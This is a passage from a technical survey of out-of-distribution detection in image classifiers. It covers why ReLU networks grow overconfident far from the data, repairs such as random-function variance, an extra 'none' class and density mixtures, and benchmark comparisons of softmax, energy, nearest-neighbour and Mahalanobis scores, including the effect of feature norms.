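Confidence levels off at a constant because the logit gap and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. Kristiadi and colleagues make the standard deviation grow faster by adding a random function to each logit. The function has mean zero, so it doesn't change the trained network's logits on average.

For a single positive input, the random function is a sum of infinitely many ReLU units whose kinks are spread evenly from zero outwards, each with a small independent random weight. At the input $x$ only the units with a kink $c$ below $x$ are active, and each contributes a variance proportional to $(x-c)^2$. Together they contribute

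$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3} .$$

With finitely many units, no new units switch on once $x$ passes the last kink, so the variance then grows only like $x^2$. A mirrored set of units covers negative inputs, and when inputs have many entries, the method averages over them.

Along a ray, the standard deviation now grows like $\alpha^{3/2}$ and the logits like $\alpha$, so the ratio of logits to standard deviation falls like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The random terms eventually become much larger than the trained logits. Because they are independent and equally large for every class, each class tends towards an equal share of the votes, and the confidence tends to $1/K$. The theorem holds for any number of classes $K$.

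Confidence can approach $1/K$ slowly. In the example network with weight variance 4, adding a variance of $x^3/3$ to the logit gap gives a confidence of 0.919 at $x=1$, 0.941 at 3, 0.913 at 10, 0.740 at 100 and 0.586 at 1,000. A larger random function would make confidence fall at smaller $x$ but would also lower it on the training examples. On image networks, Kristiadi and colleagues found that confidence reached its floor when images were scaled by fairly small multipliers, with little effect on unscaled images.

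More training data does not weaken this guarantee. The method assumes that the training inputs lie near the origin, where the random function is almost zero, so it never updates that function on the data. The extra variance at a far input therefore does not depend on the number of training examples.

That assumption also means the basic version does very little for unfamiliar photographs, whose pixels are in the normal range. A second version also adds random functions of the hidden layers' values, after rescaling them so that the training data are centred on zero. An input with unusual hidden values then gets a larger variance, so the extra variance is a kind of feature distance inside the classifier.

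On CIFAR-10, the average FPR@95 over five unfamiliar datasets was 38.9% for the ordinary network and 29.8% with a Gaussian over the last layer. The second version reached 29.6% when its scale was chosen on familiar images only, and 24.2% when noise images were also used. Nearly all of its improvement over the Gaussian alone therefore came from tuning on noise. On MNIST, most of the improvement came from the random functions, which lowered the rate from 24.8% to 3.9% before any noise was used. Tuning on noise made the probabilities on familiar images slightly less accurate. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to using one scale per layer, which cannot give outliers a high variance and nearby training images a low one.

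### An extra class that wins far away

A classifier can also have a class for "none of these", trained on images that belong to no known class. If that class has an ordinary linear logit, the network can still become confident in a known class along a ray. The class whose logit grows fastest ends up with the highest probability, and whether that is the extra class depends on the ray's direction.

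Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, compute the extra logit from the squares of the features:

$$z_{K+1} = \sum_j v_j\,\varphi_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad v_j > 0 .$$

With features $\alpha u + s$ and $u$ not zero, this logit grows like $\alpha^2$ while all the others grow at most like $\alpha$, so the probability of the extra class tends to one. The softmax therefore still gives a confident prediction far from the data, but the prediction is that the input belongs to no known class. The sum is again a squared length of the feature vector, with a separate weight for each feature. If the network normalised its features first, the sum would be bounded and the extra class might never become the most probable.

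Suppose the extra class in the example network has $v = (1, 1)$ and $b = -3$. Its logit is $x^2 - 3$, which overtakes class A's logit, $4x$, at $x = 4.65$. At $x = 10$ the probability of class A is about $2 \times 10^{-25}$. But at $x = 3$ it is 0.998, higher than the 0.980 at the training example. The theorem does not limit how far away the crossing can be. The crossing point depends on $v$ and $b$, which the network learns from images labelled as belonging to the extra class.

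Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random pictures for this purpose and tested the result on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. The table gives the FPR@95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column averages over six unfamiliar datasets with pixels in the normal range.

| Method | Noise × 10,000 | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, normal training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
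| Extra class, linear logit | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0% | 6.0% |
| Gaussian density of the features | 0% | 38.0% |

Outlier exposure works like CEDA but uses real pictures instead of noise. It helped a lot on ordinary images but not on the scaled noise. The 20% for the linear extra class is an average over five runs with an error of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would produce. This is consistent with the method's success depending on which slope happens to be steepest.

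The Gaussian density score from Mukhoti and colleagues was computed on the features of a normally trained network. It detected every far input even though the network was trained without unfamiliar examples, as expected given that feature distances grow along a ray.

The squared features made practically no difference on ordinary images, where the results for the two kinds of extra class are within each other's margin of error. The improvement there came from the 300,000 pictures, and it depends on which pictures are used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that an extra class trained on cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans but missed hamsters.

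### Mixing in a density model

The option that Hein and colleagues had set aside, a separate model of which inputs are familiar, led to the strongest guarantee of all. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one density $p_{\text{in}}$ to familiar images and another, $p_{\text{out}}$, to a large collection of miscellaneous ones. The classifier's probabilities $p_k$ then count only to the extent that the input looks familiar:

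$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_k(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)} .$$

The number $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. Since $p_k$ is at most one, a short calculation gives

$$P(k \mid x) \le \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}\right).$$

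The confidence approaches $1/K$ wherever the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ approaches zero, whatever the ReLU network outputs there. Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians over the pixels, and training constrains every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than every Gaussian in $p_{\text{in}}$, so the ratio approaches zero far from the data. The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which the confidence is close to $1/K$, much like the one for RBF networks.

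For the example network, let $p_{\text{in}}$ be an equal mixture of two Gaussians at 1 and −1 with variance 0.25, and let $p_{\text{out}}$ be a Gaussian at 0 with variance 9. The confidence is then 0.867 at $x=1$ and 0.501 at $x=3$. None of the other repairs to this network brings its confidence near 0.5 so close to the training data.

The bound also covers whole regions. Within a ball around an image, the shortest distance to each Gaussian centre sets an upper limit on $p_{\text{in}}$, and the longest distance to each centre sets a lower limit on $p_{\text{out}}$. Meinke and Hein used these limits to find the largest ball around each of 200 noise images in which their ten-class networks were certain to stay below 11% confidence. They then searched the same balls for inputs that other detectors would accept.

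For CIFAR-10, all 200 balls contained an input that scored as more familiar than the median CIFAR-10 image by softmax confidence, and the same was true for outlier exposure and for the Mahalanobis distance on the last features. The growth of feature distances along rays does not protect against this search, which is limited to inputs of moderate size and targets those with ordinary features. With ACET, the search found no such input in any of the 200 balls on CIFAR-10, but it found one in 3.0% of them on SVHN and 3.5% on CIFAR-100.

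On ordinary photographs, the density model adds little. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 95.8% for the ordinary network, 98.2% for Meinke and Hein's method and 98.8% for outlier exposure, which learned from the same miscellaneous images without a density model. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the figures were 87.3%, 94.2% and 95.3%. The density model, a mixture of 100 Gaussians over pixels, can distinguish noise from photographs but only roughly reflects what a photograph shows.

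## How much the failure matters on real images

On benchmarks with ordinary pixel values, the AUROC of softmax confidence for detecting unfamiliar images is usually far above 50%. It would be below 50% if photographs behaved like inputs far out on a ray, because unfamiliar images would then get higher confidence than familiar ones. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* reports a range of 75% to 99% across datasets and networks, and notes that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. The paper tries to explain why softmax confidence does so well despite its proven fault.

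### Why low-dimensional pictures mislead

Papers on overconfidence often show a toy classifier with two input variables whose confidence rises with distance from the training points. The example network is even simpler. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* argues that such pictures are a poor guide to image classifiers, for two reasons. In two dimensions, many of the far points are scaled-up training examples, as in the theorem, whereas the maximum pixel value limits how far a real image can be scaled up. A network with two inputs also has no patterns to extract, so its features are simple transformations of the inputs. An image network's features respond to patterns that help separate its classes, and an unfamiliar image may contain few of them.

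The paper attributes the benchmark results to two tendencies of trained networks. One is that the last layer's weight vectors spread out evenly. The paper proves that, for balanced classes and class means of fixed length, this arrangement minimises a regularised cross-entropy loss. The arrangement also makes the low-confidence region around the decision boundaries about as large as possible, leaving more room for unfamiliar images to fall inside it.

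To test whether the arrangement matters, the researchers trained a small convolutional network on three MNIST digits, with the last layer's weights frozen in different positions. They used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar images.

| Last-layer weights | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 99.5% | 0.011 | 98.6% |
| Frozen, evenly spread | 99.6% | 0.014 | 98.9% |
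| Frozen, uneven ("lopsided") | 99.2% | 0.079 | 73.6% |
| Frozen, uneven ("sandwich") | 99.5% | 0.360 | 71.6% |
| Frozen, uneven ("stack") | 99.3% | 0.276 | 69.5% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the uneven arrangements lowered AUROC by at least 25 points. Part of that drop could be because the "sandwich" network was also unsure about familiar images, since its loss of 0.360 corresponds to a typical probability of only about 0.70 for the correct digit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the "lopsided" network had a typical probability of about 0.92 and its AUROC was still poor. The experiment is good evidence that the arrangement matters, at least in a network with three classes.

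The other tendency is that deep layers respond weakly to unfamiliar content. A convolutional filter gives its largest output when a patch of its input matches the pattern in its weights. Training selects patterns that distinguish the known classes, and an unfamiliar image will usually match fewer of them, or match them in odd combinations. Its feature vector then tends to be shorter, or to point away from every weight vector. In the paper's ResNet-18 networks, both the feature norm and the largest cosine tended to be lower for unfamiliar images. (The finding about the norm does not carry over to every network, as the measurements by Zhang and Xiang already suggested.)

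The paper sums up both tendencies in one rough formula. With $K$ evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, and $\theta$ the angle between the features and the closest of them,

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,\exp\!\left[-\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert\left(\tfrac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)\right]} .$$

The formula assumes that the features have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ with every other weight vector, which is exact only when they point straight along the closest one. For ten classes it gives:

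| Feature norm | Confidence, cosine 0.9 | Confidence, cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.946 | 0.702 |

Halving the norm of the features and turning them away from the class both lower the confidence, and together they lower it more than either does alone. The formula also shows why the theorem and the benchmarks don't conflict, because scaling an input lengthens its features, while replacing a picture of a cat with one of a house number usually shortens or turns them.

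To test the filtering effect more broadly, the researchers shrank the MNIST digits to 9 × 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a network on them. They then gave the network about 100 million random black-and-white images of the same size and collected the five it classified most confidently as each digit. These images were noisy, but all contained features reminiscent of the digit.

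The result supports the idea of a filter, but the sample includes only about one in $10^{16}$ of the $2^{81}$ such images, and nearly all of it is plain noise. The test also covers only which noise images get the highest confidence. It doesn't establish that noise gets low confidence in general, and in Hein and colleagues' experiments it often did not.

### Dividing the blame in 2021

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* also tried to measure why softmax scores fall short of a perfect 100%. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small-image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They considered three causes:

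- *saturation*, where so many confidences round to exactly one that the images can no longer be ranked;
- *extrapolation and label ambiguity*, where the features of an unfamiliar image are unusual but the softmax is as confident as it is on familiar images, some of which are themselves ambiguous;
- *feature overlap*, where unfamiliar and familiar images have the same features, so no score computed from those features can separate them.

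They estimated the size of each cause by subtraction. Dividing the logits by 10 before the softmax prevents saturation, so any improvement from this step measures the first cause. These networks showed no improvement. They then replaced the softmax score with the density of a Gaussian mixture fitted to the same features, with as many components as classes. This density score can flag unusual features wherever they lie, so they attributed its advantage to the second cause. They attributed the remaining gap between the density score's performance and 100% to feature overlap.

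| Training data | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The percentages are AUROCs, and the last two columns are in points of AUROC, computed before rounding. The softmax score here is the entropy of the probabilities, which did slightly better than softmax confidence (87.7% on average).

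On average, extrapolation and ambiguity together accounted for 4.2 points of the loss, and feature overlap accounted for 7.4. But most of the loss came from the softmax on the two grey-scale datasets and from overlap on the three colour datasets. The 4.2 points are not all due to the behaviour in the theorem, because the subtraction cannot separate extrapolation from ambiguity.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the fitted density is close to the true one. A poor fit makes the density score worse, which shrinks the loss attributed to the softmax and inflates the loss attributed to overlap. The researchers tuned the mixture extensively and found it better than a kernel density estimate, but it may still fit poorly in 512 dimensions.

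*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested several scores on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 78.7%, the plain Mahalanobis distance 66.9%, and the same distance on normalised features 82.8%. If the plain distance served as the density score, the subtraction would attribute 33 points to overlap, and the loss from extrapolation would be negative. With the normalised distance, it would attribute 17 points to overlap. Both distances use the same networks, so at least 16 of the 33 points would have nothing to do with overlap. The figure of 7.4 is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the overlap, and 4.2 as a lower estimate of what a better feature score could recover.

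The researchers repeated the experiment with a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five specialised datasets, including satellite images, pets and flowers. The softmax entropy reached 99.5% on average and the density score rounded to 100.0%, so there was almost no failure to explain. However, telling a flower from a satellite image is easy, and harder tests have since replaced such comparisons.

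### Current comparisons

*Mahalanobis++* has the broadest comparison of unmodified scores, covering 44 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the FPR@95, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, for all 44 networks together and for five of them separately. The nearest-neighbour score uses normalised features, as usual, and the Mahalanobis distance does not.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
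|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 67.8 | 49.5 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 95.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.5 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 54.3 | 25.7 |
| EVA02-L | 27.0 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 25.8 | 19.7 |

The last three networks are vision transformers pretrained on larger image collections. Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

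On average, the Mahalanobis distance accepts about ten fewer unfamiliar images per hundred than softmax confidence. It beats softmax confidence in 41 of the 44 networks and the maximum logit in 36. This advantage is real but modest compared with the guarantee for far inputs. The nearest-neighbour distance performs about as well as the maximum logit.

The averages are also a poor guide to any single network. The two ResNet-50s share an architecture and training images, yet energy does better than the Mahalanobis distance on one and worse on the other. On each network, the worse of these two methods accepts over 95% of unfamiliar images, which is no better than guessing. Softmax confidence is rarely the best choice, but its worst result among the 44 is the 72.0% in the table.

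Choosing a better network often helps more than choosing a better score. Softmax confidence on EVA02-L accepts 27.0% of unfamiliar images, and the Mahalanobis distance accepts a larger share on 39 of the 44 networks.

Which score works better can even change within one network, depending on the unfamiliar images. On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance works better than softmax confidence for images that look quite different from the training data. It accepts only 3.5% of the photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, while softmax confidence accepts 21.1%. The distance works worse on SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet, accepting 81.4% of the images compared with 63.8% for softmax confidence.

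Benchmarks from 2026 show similar results. Kim and Yoon tested the same five scores on a ResNet-18 for each CIFAR dataset and on three ImageNet networks, and averaged the results from the ImageNet networks. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the FPR@95.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9 / 51.3 | 78.7 / 79.9 | 80.8 / 66.4 |
| Maximum logit | 90.0 / 40.1 | 80.3 / 78.9 | 78.1 / 65.4 |
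| Energy | 90.1 / 39.8 | 80.3 / 78.3 | 73.6 / 70.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 91.8 / 45.7 | 78.4 / 78.7 | 83.4 / 63.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1 / 66.5 | 66.9 / 90.7 | 80.2 / 62.9 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance is the worst of the five on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet it narrowly has the lowest FPR@95, but its AUROC is slightly below that of softmax confidence. An unmodified feature distance is evidently not a safe default. Normalising the features first helps considerably, and lowers the ImageNet FPR@95 to 47.4%.

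Some of the variation comes from how a network was trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The pairing of recipe and score explained another 21%, far more than either the recipe or the score did alone. Many scores did best, or nearly so, on the standard ResNet-50, which their inventors probably used to develop them.

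The same study casts doubt on the common belief that more accurate classifiers are better detectors. Averaged over all the scores, detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. Above that, the correlation between accuracy and detection was slightly negative (−0.08), but so weak that detection may simply have stopped improving.

How badly the scores fail depends mainly on how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the known classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a very hard test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They took validation images that a recent relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes and kept the 655 whose true class they could identify. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

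On an EVA02-L network, the lowest reported FPR@95 among 21 detectors was 1.2% for the plants in iNaturalist, 16.9% for NINCO (a set checked by hand to exclude known classes), and 65.0% for the new images. The best result on the new images across eight networks was 64.4%. Because the researchers picked the best detector on each dataset after seeing the results, an operator who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

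ImageNet's annotators had already mistaken each of these 655 images for a known class, so the images are not typical of what a deployed classifier meets. But they show that the difficulty lies with unscaled images that have ordinary pixel values, which even the best available feature distances miss. Bounding confidence on far inputs would not help detect them.

### Label ambiguity mistaken for unfamiliarity

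Logit-based scores also tend to rate a real image as unfamiliar when it is ambiguous between known classes, as softmax confidence did with the dog that could have been either of two breeds. This fault has no connection with rays.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested how well logit-based scores could distinguish ImageNet images to which more than one label applies from images of classes outside ImageNet. It used earlier human annotations to identify the multi-label images. The AUROC was only about 60%. The networks ranged from a ResNet-18 to a very large transformer pretrained on images from across the internet, so the weakness is not limited to small models.

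Ambiguous images also make unfamiliar images harder to reject, because they lower the confidence threshold. To accept 95% of familiar images, the threshold must be low enough to accept most of the ambiguous ones, and it then also accepts every unfamiliar image with confidence above it.

The reverse error occurs when an unfamiliar input fits one known class much better than the others. In the paper's tests on a set of striped textures, logit-based scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 ImageNet networks, those scores accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

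The paper reports an even worse result for BART, a transformer language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96.3% of the time on its own dataset. On two other datasets, the FPR@95 of the uncertainty scores was above 95% (SNLI) and above 92% (QNLI).

The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels but draws its sentences from a different source, so a confident answer may well be correct. QNLI is the fairer test because BART had not learned to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and a rate of 92% is still barely better than guessing.

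Krumpl and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how much this confusion matters. They split the familiar images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, then measured how well each score separated each group from unfamiliar images. The last column gives the AUROC for separating the two familiar groups from each other.

| Score | Correct vs unfamiliar | Wrong vs unfamiliar | Correct vs wrong |
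|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |

Misclassified images surely overlap a lot with ambiguous ones, though the two groups are not the same. Softmax confidence does slightly better than the nearest-neighbour distance on images the network gets right, and worse only on images it gets wrong. The AUROC over all familiar images is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the shares of images the network gets right and wrong. At the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, this gives 85.2% for softmax confidence and 87.9% for the nearest-neighbour distance.

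In this comparison, softmax confidence does worse entirely because of familiar images on which the network is unsure. If overconfidence on unfamiliar images were the main problem, confidence should also have done worse in the first column. The figures are averages over 56 networks and four kinds of unfamiliar image, including handwritten digits and synthetic patterns, so the result could differ for a particular network or for unfamiliar classes that closely resemble the known ones.

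The sensitivity to mistakes is a fault only for some uses of the score. A hospital that wants a doctor to look at every doubtful diagnosis needs to find both unfamiliar cases and wrong answers on familiar ones. The last column of the table suggests that softmax confidence is much better than a feature distance at finding these wrong answers, and that switching to one would lose most of that ability.

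## Inputs with small feature norms

With some networks, an all-black image has a small enough Mahalanobis distance to pass as familiar, even though it looks unlike any of the training photographs. The distance works for inputs far along a ray because their features keep growing. But a plain or nearly uniform image contains few of the patterns that the network's features respond to, so most of its features stay small and its feature vector lies near the origin. If a class mean is also near the origin, the distance is small.

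Logit-based scores usually work better on such images. As the features shrink, each logit $w_k\cdot\varphi + b_k$ approaches its constant $b_k$. If the constants are nearly equal, every class gets a probability of about $1/K$, and both the softmax confidence and the maximum logit are low.

### How a blank image passes

Suppose class A has mean (10, 0) and variance 7.9 along each axis, while class B has mean (0, 2) and variance 0.1 along each axis. If both classes have the same number of training images, the shared covariance has a variance of 4 along each axis, which is 40 times class B's variance and about half of class A's.

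| Input | Features | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to the nearer class, using that class's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | (0.3, 0.3) | 23.5 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Ordinary image of class A | (15, 0) | 6.25 | 57.25 | 3.2 |

At the threshold of 5.99, the detector accepts the blank image, which scores 0.75, and rejects the ordinary member of class A, which scores 6.25. Using each class's own variance would reverse both decisions.

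Changing the threshold does not fix this. At 5.99, the detector rejects about 22% of class A and almost none of class B. Raising the threshold to 9.1 would let the detector accept 95% of all familiar images, including the one at (15, 0), but it would also accept everything within 6 units of class B's mean, which is 19 of that class's standard deviations.

Suppose the last layer has weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) and no bias terms. The blank image's logits are then both 0.6, so its confidence is 0.5. At the mean of class B, the logits are 0 and 4 and the confidence is 0.982. Either the confidence or the maximum logit would flag the blank image.

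Confidence tends to be low near the origin, but it can be high. If the weights and constants came from the Gaussian model with the shared covariance, the constants would favour class B by 12, and the blank image would get a confidence of 0.99999.

With many features, a vector near the origin can pass even if all classes have the same covariance. Averaged over the training set, the distance from an image to its own class mean equals the number of features $m$:

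$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_{y_i}(x_i) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\big) = m .$$

For a network with 1,024 features, a distance threshold that accepts 95% of Gaussian features is about 1,100. The distance from the origin to the mean of class $c$ is $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. If this is 500 for even one class, the detector rates the origin as more familiar than a typical training image. A distance of 500 is about 12 standard deviations below the average under the Gaussian model, but the detector only flags distances that are too large.

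### Norms and distances in trained networks

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works much better on some ImageNet networks than on others. The transformer SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet images more accurately than a ViT-B/16 trained with the augreg recipe (87.1% against 84.5%). Yet when the Mahalanobis distance is used to detect unfamiliar inputs, SwinV2-B accepts 58.2% of the unfamiliar photographs in NINCO as familiar, compared with 31.3% for the ViT.

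The Gaussian model makes a prediction about feature norms that they could check. For a class with mean $\mu$ and a covariance with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varphi\rVert^2 = \sum_i \big(\lambda_i + \mu_i^2\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\lVert\varphi\rVert^2 = \sum_i \big(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\big),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the part of the mean along the $i$-th eigenvector. With many features, the norms should therefore lie close together. For 1,024 features with mean 0 and variance 1, the norm is about 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

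In SwinV2-B, the feature norms of the training images were heavy-tailed and varied much more than the fitted model predicts, both within and between classes. In the augreg ViT, the norms roughly matched the fitted model's predictions.

The assumption of a shared covariance also fitted SwinV2-B badly. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, as a squared relative difference averaged over directions and classes. This was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT, or typical mismatches of about 51% and 22%. The two-class example exaggerates the problem, with a value of 0.95.

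On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance rose with the feature norm for both ImageNet and NINCO images, so an image with a small feature norm got a low distance whether or not it was in-distribution.

Their test with artificially lengthened and shortened feature vectors supports the claim that the norm causes the failure, which a correlation alone would not establish. When the NINCO vectors were doubled in length and the ImageNet vectors left unchanged, the detector caught every NINCO image. When the NINCO vectors were cut to about half their original length, it accepted all of them. It still did at length zero, where every NINCO image had the same feature vector, the origin. For this network, then, the origin counts as familiar, as it does in the two-class example, where its distance to class B is 1.

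The problem also occurs with actual images. An earlier benchmark contains 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as single-colour pictures and noise, which any detector should catch. A detector fails on a set if its FPR@95 is 10% or more. The plain Mahalanobis distance failed on 5 of the 17 sets with a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 with SwinV2, and 14 with a transformer pretrained by CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. After feature normalisation, it failed on none.

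### What normalisation reveals and what it discards

Normalising a feature vector keeps only its direction. In the two-class example, the blank image's features become (0.71, 0.71), which is halfway between the directions of the two classes and no longer resembles a typical member of either. Normalising fixes all the failed tests, which is strong evidence that the small norm caused the failures.

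On photographs, normalising lowered the FPR@95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 ImageNet networks. The ResNet-50 with contrastive training contributed a lot to this drop, as its rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without it, the average improvement would be 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

Three networks did slightly worse with normalised features. They are the first three in this table:

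| Network | FPR@95, original features | FPR@95, normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 54.2 | 38.2 |

The two augreg networks support the explanation, because their norms were already well behaved and normalisation had little to correct. The augreg2 network in the last row provides a nearly controlled comparison. It has the same architecture as the first augreg network and started from the same pretrained weights, but its final training used a different learning rate and different image augmentations. Its norms vary widely, and normalisation helps it a great deal. Evidently a change in the last stage of training is enough to create the problem. Müller and Hein do not know why the augreg recipe avoids it.

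The results for the standard ResNet-50 need another explanation. Normalising lowered its FPR@95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on the two test sets whose classes are most like ImageNet's, but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the other three, which include textures and plants. For this network, the norm contained useful information about the more obviously unfamiliar images, and normalising removed that information, just as it removes the growth of the features along a ray.

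*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes the same trade-off: normalising separates the content of an image from the classifier's confidence in it. The paper fitted a flexible density model to features. Images with longer original vectors got higher densities when the features were normalised, but not when the original features were used. Direction and length thus carry partly overlapping information, so removing the length may discard less information than it seems.

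### Whether unfamiliar images have shorter feature vectors

Several papers found that unfamiliar images tend to have short feature vectors and offered reasons for it. If this held reliably, the norm alone would be a useful OOD score, with a low norm indicating an unfamiliar image.

Vaze and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the feature norms of test images from those classes and from the other four. All images had similar norms at the start of training. As training went on, the norms grew much more for images from the six training classes than for images from the other four.

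One explanation for these small norms starts from the cross-entropy loss. A longer feature vector lowers the loss for images the network classifies correctly but raises it for images it gets wrong, so training tends to keep the vectors of difficult images short. Images from unknown classes presumably resemble the difficult ones.

They also recommend the maximum logit over softmax confidence, arguing that the softmax cancels the information in the norm. The softmax does keep some of that information, because the norm scales the gaps between the logits, but once a confidence is close to one, a longer feature vector barely changes it. With their best training, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 93.6% on the CIFAR-10 task, compared with 90.1% for softmax confidence. On a harder task with 20 known classes, the two were nearly equal, at 83.0% and 82.7%.

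Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue more generally, in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, that logit-based detectors work mainly because unfamiliar objects fail to activate familiar features, and much less because the network detects anything new. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from known classes had an average of about 10 features with values above 1, compared with about 6 for images from unknown classes.

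Researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains. To find features that respond to an object and raise the logit of its class, they blurred the object in each familiar image and recorded which features changed. On 857 images of other kinds of object, weaker responses from these features explained nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. For the most novel-looking image, object-sensitive features lowered the logit by 7.5 points in total, and these weaker responses accounted for 6.2 points of that.

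The hypothesis implies that hiding a familiar object makes it look unfamiliar. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred familiar objects with unblurred unfamiliar ones, the AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. A detector based on the maximum logit would raise false alarms for partly hidden familiar objects.

They also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it considers only the features relevant to each class. The AUROCs agreed:

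| Familiar data | Maximum logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 classes | 88.3% | 87.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.7% | 72.6% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette, 6 classes | 81.4% | 78.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, dissimilar unknown classes | 81.8% | 78.5% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, similar unknown classes | 73.2% | 71.8% | 51.5% |

On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the distance did worse than guessing because unfamiliar images tended to lie closer to a class mean than familiar ones. Short feature vectors near the middle of the feature space would produce this pattern. But the prediction does not hold for networks in general, since the plain Mahalanobis distance beat the maximum logit on 36 of the 44 ImageNet networks in *Mahalanobis++*.

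Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) give a third explanation in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They object to Vaze and colleagues' account because the norm still separates familiar from unfamiliar images even when strong weight decay makes all norms shrink during training. They prove that the norm can itself be a kind of logit.

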